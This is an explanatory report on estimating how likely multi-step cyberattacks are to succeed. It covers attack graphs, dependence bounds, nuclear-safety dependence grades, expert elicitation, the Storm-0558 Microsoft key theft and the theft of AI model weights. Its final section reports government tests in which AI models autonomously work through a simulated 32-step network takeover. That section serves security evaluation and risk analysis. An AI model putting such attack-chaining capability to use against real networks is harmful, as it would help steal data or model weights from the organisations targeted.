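Even after the correction, the administrator did not accept that both servers were at high risk. Most of the flaws were in programs that someone would have to open on the server, and people rarely did. The researchers had assumed an 80 percent chance that a user would open them. They argue that a mathematically sound method makes such mistakes easier to find, because an odd result must come from the inputs or assumptions, not from how the figures were combined.

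*An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method*, a companion study by Zhang, Ou and colleagues, compared the results for seven of the department's servers with the underlying scan reports. For example, one server had a likelihood of 52 percent and another 82 percent, and the reports supported that order. These checks show that the method can rank machines sensibly, but not that half of all attackers would take over the first server, because neither an administrator's opinion nor a list of flaws measures how often attacks succeed.

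Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the whole network and tries everything. An outsider who must explore the network first may overlook the best route. The assumption suits a worst-case estimate, particularly for a state-backed team with months to prepare, but it makes the result too high for a typical attacker.

### The cost of exact calculation

An exact calculation has to consider every combination of the shared states, and each additional state can double the work. Conditional probability tables grow in the same way, so a step that depends on ten earlier events needs a table with 1,024 rows.

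Homer and colleagues timed their program on invented networks in which each group of similar machines had ten flaws. With ten groups in each part of the network, it finished within three seconds. With 100 groups, it took under two minutes if the longest attack crossed between parts of the network once, and about 47 minutes if it crossed three times. The researchers considered networks of this size large enough for realistic cases but acknowledged that the time could grow exponentially in the worst case.

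Matthews and colleagues gave up some accuracy for speed. Their program multiplies likelihoods as though they were independent and blocks repeat visits to the same state. It took about two and a half hours to process a synthetic graph of 15,000 nodes, enough for about 750 machines with five flaws each, even when every node that could belong to a loop did. On three realistic test networks of 10 to 15 machines, it took 3 to 12 seconds.

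The researchers compared the program with an exact method on loop-free graphs of 2 to 26 nodes and found an average error of about 1.1 percentage points. The exact method took as long on 24 nodes as the program did on 11,500, so they could not check the program's accuracy on large graphs. Individual nodes can also have much larger errors than the average. In one example in the paper, assuming independence gives 78 percent, while the exact answer is 71 percent.

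*Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, by Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, proposes faster algorithms for exact calculation. According to Matthews and colleagues, this approach divides the network into clusters, so the running time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes.

For a graph with a few dozen attack vectors, simulation is a simpler option. In each trial, a computer uses the conditional likelihoods to decide at random whether each step works, then checks whether the attacker can reach the target. Running 10,000 trials for the OC2 example would usually give an answer within 0.7 percentage points of 12.75%. Shared steps and loops cause no difficulty because the computer decides only once per trial whether a given step works.

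### Unreliable inputs and missing routes

A more exact calculation does not make the inputs more accurate. Many of these studies derive their conditional likelihoods from CVSS, which measures severity, not probability. Frigault and colleagues divide the base score by 10, so they treat a flaw with the maximum score as certain to be exploited once the attacker can reach it. Since the base score also reflects damage, a flaw that is hard to exploit can receive a high likelihood just because its effects would be severe.

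Poolsappasit and colleagues avoid this by using only the part of the score that rates how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. Homer and colleagues and Matthews and colleagues use a single element of it, the complexity of the attack, but convert the same grades into different probabilities:

| Complexity of the attack | Homer and colleagues | Matthews and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 71% |
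| Medium | 60% | 61% |
| High | 20% | 35% |

Three high-complexity steps in a row would succeed 0.8 percent of the time with one set of figures and 4.3 percent with the other. In the company with the database server, switching to Matthews and colleagues' figures lowers the original risk to the database only slightly, from 47 to 44 percent, but raises the risk that remains after fixing the workstations from 12 to 21 percent. Fixing the workstations still looks worthwhile, but much less effective.

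Graphs built from automatic scans also leave out whatever the scanner can't find. A scan can list known software flaws and the connections between machines, but not unreported flaws or whether an employee would accept a bribe. Analysts can add human steps by hand, as Homer and colleagues did for visits to malicious websites, but they must then supply the likelihoods themselves. To allow for unknown flaws, Poolsappasit and colleagues suggest replacing some zeros in the conditional probability tables with small positive numbers.

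The effect of a missing route depends on where it joins the graph. In the OC2 example, suppose the analyst forgot another way to gain a foothold, with an independent 30 percent chance of success. Including it would raise the combined likelihood only from 12.75 to 13.4 percent, because the attacker usually gets a foothold anyway. If the analyst instead forgot a 10 percent chance of bribing someone to hand over the weights, the correct figure would be 21.5 percent. The bribe has a larger effect, despite its much lower chance of success, because it avoids every later step at which the other routes might fail.

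## Estimating when the dependence between steps is unknown

An attack graph needs a conditional likelihood for every step, but an analyst often has only a separate rating for each vector and a vague sense that the steps are connected. The analyst can still estimate a combined likelihood. Assuming nothing about the connection gives a safe but wide range, and each further assumption narrows the range but may be wrong.

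### Limits that hold for any dependence

Suppose an attacker needs three steps, and each succeeds in 50 percent of operations. If all three succeed in the same operations, the whole attack works 50 percent of the time. If two of the steps never succeed in the same operation, perhaps because they work against different kinds of company, the attack never works. If the steps are independent, it works 12.5 percent of the time. When the dependence is unknown, any figure from 0 to 50 percent is possible.

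The general limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n steps,

sum of the p's − (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ smallest p.

The upper limit on a chain's probability of success is the probability of its least likely step. The lower limit comes from adding the probabilities that each step fails. If three steps each succeed 95 percent of the time, each fails 5 percent of the time, so the chain fails at most 15 percent of the time and succeeds at least 85 percent of the time.

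| Chance of each of three steps | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| 80% | 40% | 51% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.1% | 10% |

The range is enough for some decisions. A developer that would accept at most a 20 percent chance of theft has to improve its defences in the first two rows and can leave them alone in the last. The third row is the only one where it needs to study further how the steps are connected.

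The last row also shows how much assuming independence can favour the defender. When every step is unlikely, that assumption gives an estimate very close to the bottom of the range, and the true probability could be a hundred times higher. The beta-factor model for backup equipment is one way to choose a value in between.

These bounds hold for inclusive likelihoods but can fail for stand-alone ones. In the earlier example of an employee's account and the servers behind it, the two-step chain succeeded 30 percent of the time, even though the second step had a stand-alone likelihood of only 10 percent. RAND's scores are probably close to inclusive, so they are reasonable inputs, although two scores in one column may describe different attackers. For an OC2 operation that goes through social engineering, wider access and a less secure copy of the weights, the scores are 4, 3 and 2, which gives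 a range of 0 to 40 percent for that route.

Analysts can raise the lower limit with the modest assumption that completing the earlier steps never makes a later one less likely to succeed. The chain then succeeds at least as often as it would if the steps were independent. For three steps that each have a 50 percent chance of success, the range shrinks from 0–50 percent to 12.5–50 percent. The assumption fails if the first break-in sets off an alarm or uses up most of the attackers' money.

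Measuring a single connection narrows the range further. If a company's own testers start with the first step complete and manage the second 80 percent of the time, the first two steps together succeed 40 percent of the time. The range for all three is then 20 to 40 percent, even though nobody has studied the third step.

### Grades of dependence borrowed from nuclear safety

An analyst may be confident that two steps are connected but unable to estimate how strongly. Nuclear engineers have long had this problem with human error. An operator who misreads one instrument may be more likely to misread the next, but few plants have recorded enough double errors to measure the increase.

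The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) lets the analyst choose a grade in words and converts it to a probability. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, described the approach in a draft for the NRC, and the final version followed in 1983. If p is the chance of the second error by itself, the chance after a first error is:

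| Dependence | Formula | If p is 20% | If p is 50% | Three events in a row at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) ÷ 20 | 24% | 52.5% | 14% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) ÷ 7 | 31% | 57% | 16% |
| High | (1 + p) ÷ 2 | 60% | 75% | 28% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Low dependence closes a twentieth of the gap between p and 1, moderate dependence a seventh, and high dependence half. The last column shows the result of applying the same grade at both links of a three-event chain. Its top row matches independence and its bottom row matches the upper Fréchet bound, so the grades divide up the range that remains once the analyst has ruled out negative dependence.

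Even the lowest grade of dependence has a large effect on the estimate for rare events. If p is 0.1 percent, low dependence raises it to 5.1 percent, about 50 times as high. An analyst who assumes low dependence by default, thinking it makes little difference, could greatly overstate the chance that two strong defences fail together.

The analyst can apply the grades to an intrusion by replacing the operator's errors with the attacker's successes. The stand-alone likelihood corresponds to p, the chance without any influence from the earlier event. In the example of the employee's account, high dependence would raise the chance of reaching the servers from 10 percent to 55 percent, close to the true 60. Starting from the inclusive 35 percent would give 67.5 percent, which is too high because the 35 percent already includes some of the help from the account.

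### Evidence for the grades

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the shares of a twentieth, a seventh and a half have no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, add that the grades do not consistently cover the possible degrees of dependence. For instance, no grade falls between a seventh and a half.

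Yang and Park estimated the shares from an experiment in which students operated a simulated nuclear plant. Professional operators rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. Yang and Park counted how often a student who failed one task also failed a later one. In the eight pairs of tasks they list, the estimated share of the gap ranged from 20 to 100 percent, and all eight exceeded THERP's figure for moderate dependence.

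These estimates are preliminary and probably too high. Each is based on 12 to 16 students, of whom only one or two failed both tasks, and the list omits pairs in which nobody did. Yang and Park also assumed that a student unaffected by earlier errors would fail any task just 0.1 percent of the time, although 6 to 33 percent of students failed the first task, depending on the pair. In one pair, a fifth of those who failed the first task also failed the second. That implies a share of 20 percent under the 0.1 percent assumption, but no dependence if a fifth of students would have failed the second task anyway.

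Using THERP for intrusions is an analogy, because none of this is evidence about attackers. The analogy is closest when the events are human errors. A security analyst who dismisses one alert as a false alarm may well dismiss the next, for much the same reasons an operator misreads two instruments. The analogy is weaker for a stolen password, because the password either opens the second system or does not.

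Newer NRC guidance asks for reasons instead of a single grade. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, tell analysts to work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the second. They first check whether the two actions share a system, a location, staff or a procedure, or occur close together in time. In the quick version of the method, each connection that matters receives its own probability, and the analyst combines these with the original chance using the at-least-one formula. With invented figures, a 10 percent event with two connections worth 20 and 30 percent would become

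1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50, or 50 percent.

The same questions are a useful checklist for the steps in an intrusion. If two servers share an administrator, for example, an analyst can name that connection and assign it a number, which a colleague can dispute.

However, one practice from nuclear safety would be harmful here. Kichline and colleagues note that analysts currently give no credit for success, so completing one action correctly does not lower the estimated chance of failing the next. This is cautious for a power plant because it can only make accidents look more likely, but giving an attacker no credit for earlier successes would make theft look less likely.

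Two operators who need the same tool are more likely to fail together, but sharing a resource can also make outcomes less likely to coincide. Two attack steps that need the same money are less likely to both succeed, because money spent on one is unavailable for the other.

### Asking experts about each step in turn

Swain and Guttmann preferred calculating conditional probabilities from data to using their grades. Without data, they preferred to judge the probabilities directly from the nature of the tasks. For an intrusion, an assessor could estimate how many of 100 operations that already control an employee's account would reach the servers.

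The most detailed attempt to do this for AI and cybersecurity is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to OC5 espionage, to estimate how much AI increases the yearly damage. The work had six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
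2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that could indicate how much help AI gives.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if an AI system could solve test tasks of increasing difficulty.
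6. Combine the answers by simulation.

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided each attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It has 14 tactics, each a goal such as gaining initial access, moving between machines or sending out stolen data. Under each tactic it lists techniques, which are specific ways to achieve that goal.

The researchers considered building an attack tree of a typical network but decided against it. One network could not represent a whole class of targets, there was little data at that level of detail, and experts might never finish estimating all the probabilities. A model with at most 14 tactics is much easier to complete.

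The model includes a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. The researchers sometimes assigned a 100 percent chance of success to researching the target and preparing tools, because they did not count an attack that never got that far as an attempt. Good preparation then raises the chance of success at later steps. In some scenarios, they treated evading defences in a similar way to avoid counting the same obstacle twice.

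Attackers may use one tactic several times in an attack. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a single joint probability that covers every use, which keeps the number of questions manageable but makes each one harder to answer. Suppose an intruder must move between machines three times. The first move has a 50 percent chance of success, and each later one has a 90 percent chance because the same method usually works again. The joint probability is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 40 percent. An expert who thought only of the first move would answer 50 percent, and one who treated all three moves as equally hard and independent would answer 12.5 percent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts have a lot to keep in mind and may answer less accurately as a result.

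### Combining the experts' answers

The chance that an attack succeeds can be estimated by multiplying the probabilities of its tactics, each conditional on the previous tactic's success. This is exact if completing one tactic implies that the attacker completed all the earlier ones, or if the earlier ones don't affect the next tactic's probability once the previous one has succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous tactic alone is enough because an attack fails if any of its tactics fails, but that argument is incomplete.

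In the earlier example of weak and strong targets, conditioning each of the four steps only on the one before gives 0.5 × 0.82³, or 28 percent. That is below the true 33 percent, but much closer than the 6 percent from assuming independence. Experts who picture an attack in progress probably assume that every earlier step has worked, in which case they give the right conditional likelihoods however the question is worded.

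The model can represent a tactic that requires several techniques, one where any of several techniques is enough, or one where the attacker can try only one of several. When any technique is enough, the model treats them as independent, so a weakness they share can still distort the result for that tactic.

For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Murray and colleagues turned each answer into a probability distribution and drew thousands of random values from these distributions. All the values in each draw came from the same expert. An expert who thinks attackers are strong tends to give high figures for every step, so averaging the experts' figures for each step before multiplying would make the whole chain look too unlikely, just as averaging over weak and strong targets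 does.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, an OC3 ransomware attack on a small company. Even that required nine experts to make about 50 estimates each per round, over two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

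### What the model found and what it leaves out

With the AI systems current in October 2025, estimated total damage and the chance that an attack succeeds each rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increases. Gaining initial access and moving between machines were among the tactics that most influenced success, although the pattern varied a good deal.

In the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 percent lower. Even small errors in probabilities can compound across a chain of steps. If the probability of each of eight steps were estimated 6 percent too low, the product would be 39 percent too low.

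In the OC5 espionage scenario, the nearest to the theft of model weights, the model produced the odd result that access to current AI lowered the risk. The explanation in the language model's output was that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues attribute the fall to both effects, so it may partly reflect the method. They describe all their figures as illustrative and advise against using them for decisions.

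They also list simplifications in the model that matter for combined attacks. Each tactic either succeeds or fails, so a break-in that works but leaves traces counts the same as a clean one. The model follows a single path, so it leaves out the chance of succeeding by another route, and it cannot represent a tactic that helps but isn't necessary.

Optional steps are common in real intrusions, and a chain of required steps can't represent them well. Suppose an intruder has a 50 percent chance of switching off a monitoring system. The next step succeeds 80 percent of the time with monitoring off and 30 percent with it on, so its overall chance of success is 55 percent. Treating the optional step as necessary gives 40 percent, and leaving it out gives 30. A Bayesian attack graph can include the optional step with one extra table, but the experts then have to answer another question.

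Better elicitation can't fully make up for missing records. Murray and colleagues wanted data on failed attacks as well as successful ones, but attackers rarely publish either, and victims can report only what they detect. This makes the team's estimates easier to criticise individually than to check against results.

### Time and money that steps share

All the methods so far treat a step as either working or not. Many steps would work eventually, but the attacker may run out of time or money first. The separate ratings can then overstate the combined likelihood, because each is estimated as if the whole budget were available for one vector.

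Simulations can account for how long each attack step takes. The Meta Attack Language, for example, is a notation for describing the components of a type of system, the attack steps possible against each component and the defences that block them. Analysts can give each step a probability distribution for its duration. The computer then draws a time for every step and calculates how soon the attacker could reach each part of the system. A step that needs two footholds can't start until the attacker has both, while a foothold that several steps could provide is available as soon as one of them succeeds.

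An OC4 operation has a year. If each of its steps takes either two months or seven, with equal probability, any one step is certain to finish in time. Two steps in a row take 4, 9 or 14 months, so they finish within the year 75 percent of the time. Three in a row finish within the year only 50 percent of the time. An analyst who multiplied the steps' separate likelihoods, each 100 percent, would wrongly estimate 100 percent for both sequences.

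An earlier step can cancel the effect by making a later one faster. If completing the first step halves the time for the second, the two steps take at most ten and a half months, and the operation always finishes. Having 100 people also helps, because separate teams can work on unconnected steps at the same time.

Dependence between the times also matters, because a shared cause can make an attacker more likely to meet a tight deadline but less likely to meet a loose one. If a target's weak security makes both steps fast and strong security makes both slow, the pair takes either 4 months or 14. The chance of finishing within five months is then higher than if the times were independent, at 50 percent instead of 25, but the chance of finishing within a year falls from 75 to 50 percent.

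The same logic applies to money. If each of two steps costs $300,000 or $900,000 with equal probability, a syndicate with $1 million can always afford either step alone but both only 25 percent of the time. To include eviction, the simulation can draw a random detection date and count the theft as successful only if the attacker finishes before then.

The added realism requires more inputs. RAND's classes give total budgets and durations, but its feasibility scores don't include how long each vector takes or what it costs. An analyst has to estimate a distribution for each step rather than a single conditional likelihood. The effort is most worthwhile when the steps are feasible but slow, such as planting an employee or copying out terabytes of data under a transfer limit.

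### Attackers who choose their route

People who assess terrorism risk often multiply three numbers: threat, the chance that someone attacks; vulnerability, the chance that the attack succeeds; and consequence, the damage if it does. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised this formula in 2008, partly because it leaves out correlations between the three. Attackers tend to choose targets that are both weak and valuable, so the threat depends on the other two.

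The same problem arises when an attacker chooses between routes to model weights. Suppose one route succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent, and the attacker can attempt only one. An analyst who assumes that attackers choose each route half of the time calculates an 85 percent chance of theft. If the first route is closed and the analyst still assumes that half of attempts use it, the estimate falls to 40 percent. But an attacker who knows the odds takes the better available route, so the chance of theft is 90 percent before the closure and 80 percent after it. The closure therefore reduces the chance of theft by 10 percentage points, while the analyst would expect a reduction of 45.

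Murray and colleagues also multiply together the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. They partly avoid Cox's objection because they re-estimate all four for each level of AI ability, and they recognise that a higher success rate might attract more attackers. They don't describe in detail how defenders would react, although defenders adapt too.

An attacker can also choose a method during an operation, after learning about the target. Suppose an intruder with a foothold has two methods of continuing and time for only one. Against half of companies, the first works 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. Against the other half, the figures are reversed. Each method therefore has an average likelihood of 50 percent, which is also the success rate of an intruder who chooses in advance. An intruder who can tell which kind of company the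 target is succeeds 80 percent of the time.

An attacker who adapts well does at least as well as one with the best fixed plan, because the adaptive attacker can always ignore what they find and follow that plan. But looking around can get an attacker evicted. If that happened 10 percent of the time, the intruder in the example would still succeed 72 percent of the time. If it happened 40 percent of the time, the intruder would succeed only 48 percent of the time and would do better to choose blindly, which works 50 percent of the time. Attackers also misjudge what they see. One who identified the company correctly three times out of four, with no risk of eviction, would succeed 65 percent of the time.

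Experts who rate each route separately across all companies would give both routes a 3, and those scores wouldn't show that an informed choice between them should be rated 4 or 5. It would be better to ask the experts how often an attacker with this foothold gets through by taking whichever route looks best on arrival.

Being able to choose a way in can raise an intruder's chance of success only so far. An intruder with time to try both ways would succeed 84 percent of the time against either kind of company, since both attempts would fail only 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percent, of the time. The attack-graph method of Homer and colleagues assumes that the attacker tries every route. If the conditional likelihoods are right, and extra attempts use no resources and carry no risk of detection, its result is an upper limit on the chance of success for an attacker who has to choose.

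## What recorded intrusions and multi-step tests show

By December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), so analysts had no known case to check their estimates against. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no thefts have happened, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place and has no reason to announce it. If each theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, three thefts would all stay hidden about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

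The evidence on combined attacks comes instead from intrusions with other targets and from tests on simulated networks. Records of intrusions show how attackers combined steps against real defenders, but they mostly cover attackers who succeeded. The simulated tests also include failed attacks, but so far the networks in them have had no defenders.

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals through Microsoft's cloud service. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of government and private-sector experts, interviewed 20 organisations for the official account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024),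 and judged the group to be affiliated with China.

When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that proves who they are, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who holds such a key can forge tokens. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and used it to forge tokens and log in as its victims.

Two barriers should have prevented this. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021, and a consumer key should never have opened an organisation's account. The first barrier failed because Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, stopped doing so in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process, and had no automatic warning about old keys. The second failed because Microsoft had started listing the active keys for both kinds of account in one place without adequately updating the software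 that had to tell them apart. For some applications, including email, the system then accepted either kind of key.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, about a month after the first known access. The department had paid for a premium service that logged access to mailboxes, and its security team had written its own alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". Few if any of the other victims had bought the same logs.

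### Weaknesses that mattered in combination

The Board considered what would have happened if Microsoft had avoided each error:

| Error avoided | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Leaving the 2016 key active | The stolen key would not have worked in 2023 |
| Accepting consumer keys for organisations' accounts | Storm-0558 could have read personal accounts, but not those of the State Department or any other organisation |
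| Failing to check for tokens that Microsoft's own system could not have produced | Microsoft would probably have stopped or detected the intrusion |

Storm-0558 could read an organisation's email only because it had the signing key, the key was still valid and the token check was flawed. An outsider could not exploit the flaw without a signing key, and the key alone gave access only to consumer accounts. Together they gave access to essentially any account on Microsoft's email service. Rated on its own, the flaw's likelihood of exploitation would therefore have been close to zero, but it was close to 100 percent for an attacker who held the key and knew about the flaw.

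Just before the attack, the key was already valid and the flaw already existed in Microsoft's systems, so neither depended on the attacker's luck. An analyst who gave each of the three conditions a 10 percent chance and multiplied them would have estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000, mostly because the analyst knew so little about those systems.

The errors may also have had a shared cause. The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that any one of them might be understandable, but that together they pointed to a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority. This judgement relies partly on hindsight, because a review that starts from a breach will find errors at almost any company. It is more convincing because the Board also examined other large cloud providers and found protections that Microsoft lacked.

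When Microsoft disabled the key in late June, Storm-0558 almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes. The group may also have had long practice at attacking login systems. Security companies link it to the 2009 intrusions at Google and more than two dozen other companies, and to the 2011 theft of the secret keys behind RSA's login codes, which tens of millions of people used. A rating based on a first-time attacker would be too low for a group that had studied login systems for 14 years.

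### Links that remain unproven

Microsoft could not tell the Board how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023, it publicly said the most probable explanation was that a system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory that accidentally contained the key. Under this explanation, staff then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 could have reached it through an engineer's account.

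Microsoft soon realised that it had found no snapshot containing the key, but did not publicly correct the statement until March 2024. Its leading hypothesis at that point was still that mistakes had let the key leave the protected system and that the group had found it through the engineer's account.

Storm-0558 did get into Microsoft's network through that engineer's account. It was there between April and August 2021 and looked for information about identity systems. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before Microsoft bought the engineer's employer, Affirmed Networks, in 2020 and gave the engineer a corporate login. However, Microsoft has no direct evidence that this intrusion led to the theft of the key.

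An attack graph that runs from the engineer's device through the snapshot and the key to the Commerce Secretary's inbox would have a guess in the middle. An analyst who used the case to estimate how often a compromised device leads to a stolen signing key would be counting a link that may not exist.

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, in which a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had accessed highly sensitive corporate email accounts. The US government has attributed the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Nearly two months later, Microsoft said the group had also reached some source code and internal systems. Storm-0558 used one key against many of Microsoft's customers, whereas Midnight Blizzard reached several kinds of system within Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not investigate the second case and does not trace the steps between the email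 and the code, but it took the case as further evidence that Microsoft's weaknesses were general. Two groups working for different states got into the same company in quick succession, which is more likely if the company's security is weak in many areas.

### Why known successes give no success rates

These cases show that combinations can work, but not how often. Nobody outside Storm-0558 knows how many other companies' keys it tried and failed to steal. Even a complete list of successful intrusions would not be enough. Suppose that attackers carry out 1,000 operations, of which 100 succeed, and that 80 of the 100 involved a stolen password. The effect of the password depends on how many of the 900 failures also involved one:

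| Operations with a stolen password | Success rate with one | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 of 800, or 10% | 20 of 200, or 10% |
| 200 | 80 of 200, or 40% | 20 of 800, or 2.5% |

Both rows have the same list of successes, but stolen passwords make no difference to the chance of success in the first row and make success 16 times as likely in the second.

Known successful intrusions are also a biased sample because, like Mandiant's dwell times, they leave out intrusions that nobody discovered. Storm-0558's intrusion was discovered because one customer had bought extra logs. Microsoft's published start date of 15 May followed from a standard practice of keeping logs for 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier.

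### Techniques that occur together

Larger collections of cases can at least show which techniques attackers tend to use together. The ATT&CK catalogue records which techniques each known hacking group and malicious program has reportedly used. In *Learning the Associations of MITRE ATT&CK Adversarial Techniques*, Al-Shaer, Spring and Christou (2020) looked for patterns in the entries for 66 groups and 204 programs. They marked each of 209 techniques as present or absent in each entry and left out programs with fewer than five techniques.

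They measured the connection between two techniques with the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no data. It is 0 if there is no connection and 1 if the techniques always occur together. Suppose that 20 of the 66 groups use technique A, 20 use technique B and 15 use both. If there were no connection, only about 6 groups would use both. Another 5 groups use only A, 5 use only B and 41 use neither, so

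φ = (15 × 41 − 5 × 5) ÷ √(20 × 46 × 20 × 46) = 0.64.

Al-Shaer and colleagues then merged techniques into clusters step by step, starting with the most closely connected. To decide where to stop, they ran the same procedure on random data and chose a cut-off that random data would reach at most 5 percent of the time. This gave 37 clusters for the groups and 61 for the programs. By their measure, 78 percent of the techniques in the groups' clusters were highly predictable from others in the same cluster. For the programs' clusters, the figure was 60 percent. Six security experts agreed with 93 percent of the clusters.

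The evidence for these patterns is weaker than the percentages suggest. The researchers calculated predictability from the same data they used to form the clusters, so the 78 percent does not measure how well the clusters would predict a new intrusion. Their test of whether the data contained clusters gave 0.60 for the groups and 0.63 for the programs, on a scale where random data score about 0.5 and strongly clustered data nearly 1. The experts may also have found it easy to explain a cluster once they had seen it.

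Even a reliable pattern would not show that one step made another easier. One cluster contains data destruction, data encryption and disk structure wiping, which are all ways of making data unusable. An attacker might use several to be thorough, but none makes the others easier. Two techniques can also occur together because one popular tool performs both, or because investigators who find the first know to look for the second. Each group's entry also combines reports about that group, so two techniques in it may come from different operations.

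Al-Shaer and colleagues acknowledge that clustering may not reveal how two techniques are related. They leave that judgment to experts, and leave it to future research to find which techniques are preconditions for others. In the example above, 75 percent of the groups that use A also use B. That figure describes which techniques groups are known to use, not how likely an attacker is to use B after A.

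Later studies used other methods and more data. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022) derives rules for predicting one technique from another and links them in a network to find the most central techniques. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Know Your Adversary's Next Move with TIE* (2024) describes a prediction tool trained on more than 6,200 reports, which cover 96 percent of ATT&CK's techniques. A larger sample makes accidental patterns less likely, but the reports still describe only intrusions that somebody discovered. Such tools can help a security team decide what to look for next during an intrusion. They can also suggest which links in an attack graph to ask experts about, though the experts must still estimate the probability of each link.

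### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Simulated attacks provide a count of failed attempts, which incident records lack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. To take it over, an attacker must complete a sequence of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AI models attempt this without human help, starting with access to the network.

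In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs, by a model from Anthropic. A later version of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports newer results, for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

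| Model | Average steps completed | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

These rates are very uncertain because each comes from only ten attempts. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true rate between about 7 and 65 percent, and one that finishes 6 of 10 could have a true rate between about 26 and 88 percent.

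Repeated attempts on the same network did not all succeed or fail together. The same model sometimes finished and sometimes did not, so retrying after a failure would have helped. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, so RAND's smallest budget of $1,000 would pay for 11 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model that finished one in ten would have a 69 percent chance of finishing at least one of the 11.

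### Steady attrition or a few hard steps

If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 attempts in 10 would imply a 96.3 percent chance of success per step. Attempts would then fail at a steady rate, and many would stop early. The average number of completed steps is one way to check this.

Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, or about 220 across its ten attempts. The three finished attempts account for 96 of those steps, so the seven failed attempts completed about 124, or about 17.7 each. If each step had a 96.3 percent chance of success, failed attempts would average 12.4 steps. Kimi K3's failed attempts also got further than expected, averaging 15.3 steps instead of 9.8.

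Opus 4.6 fits the same pattern. If all the steps were equally hard, its average of 16 would imply that 22 percent of attempts finish, and there would be about a 9 percent chance that none of its ten attempts did. None did. Any one of these differences could be chance, but together the three suggest that models pass the early steps fairly reliably and fail more often on later ones.

The published progress curves suggest the same. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes an AISI chart with nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover, on which older models such as GPT-4o level off early. However, AISI cautions that these curves cannot show whether a model stalls because one step is too hard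 or because it loses track of a long task. Success rates for each step would help settle this, but AISI has not published them.

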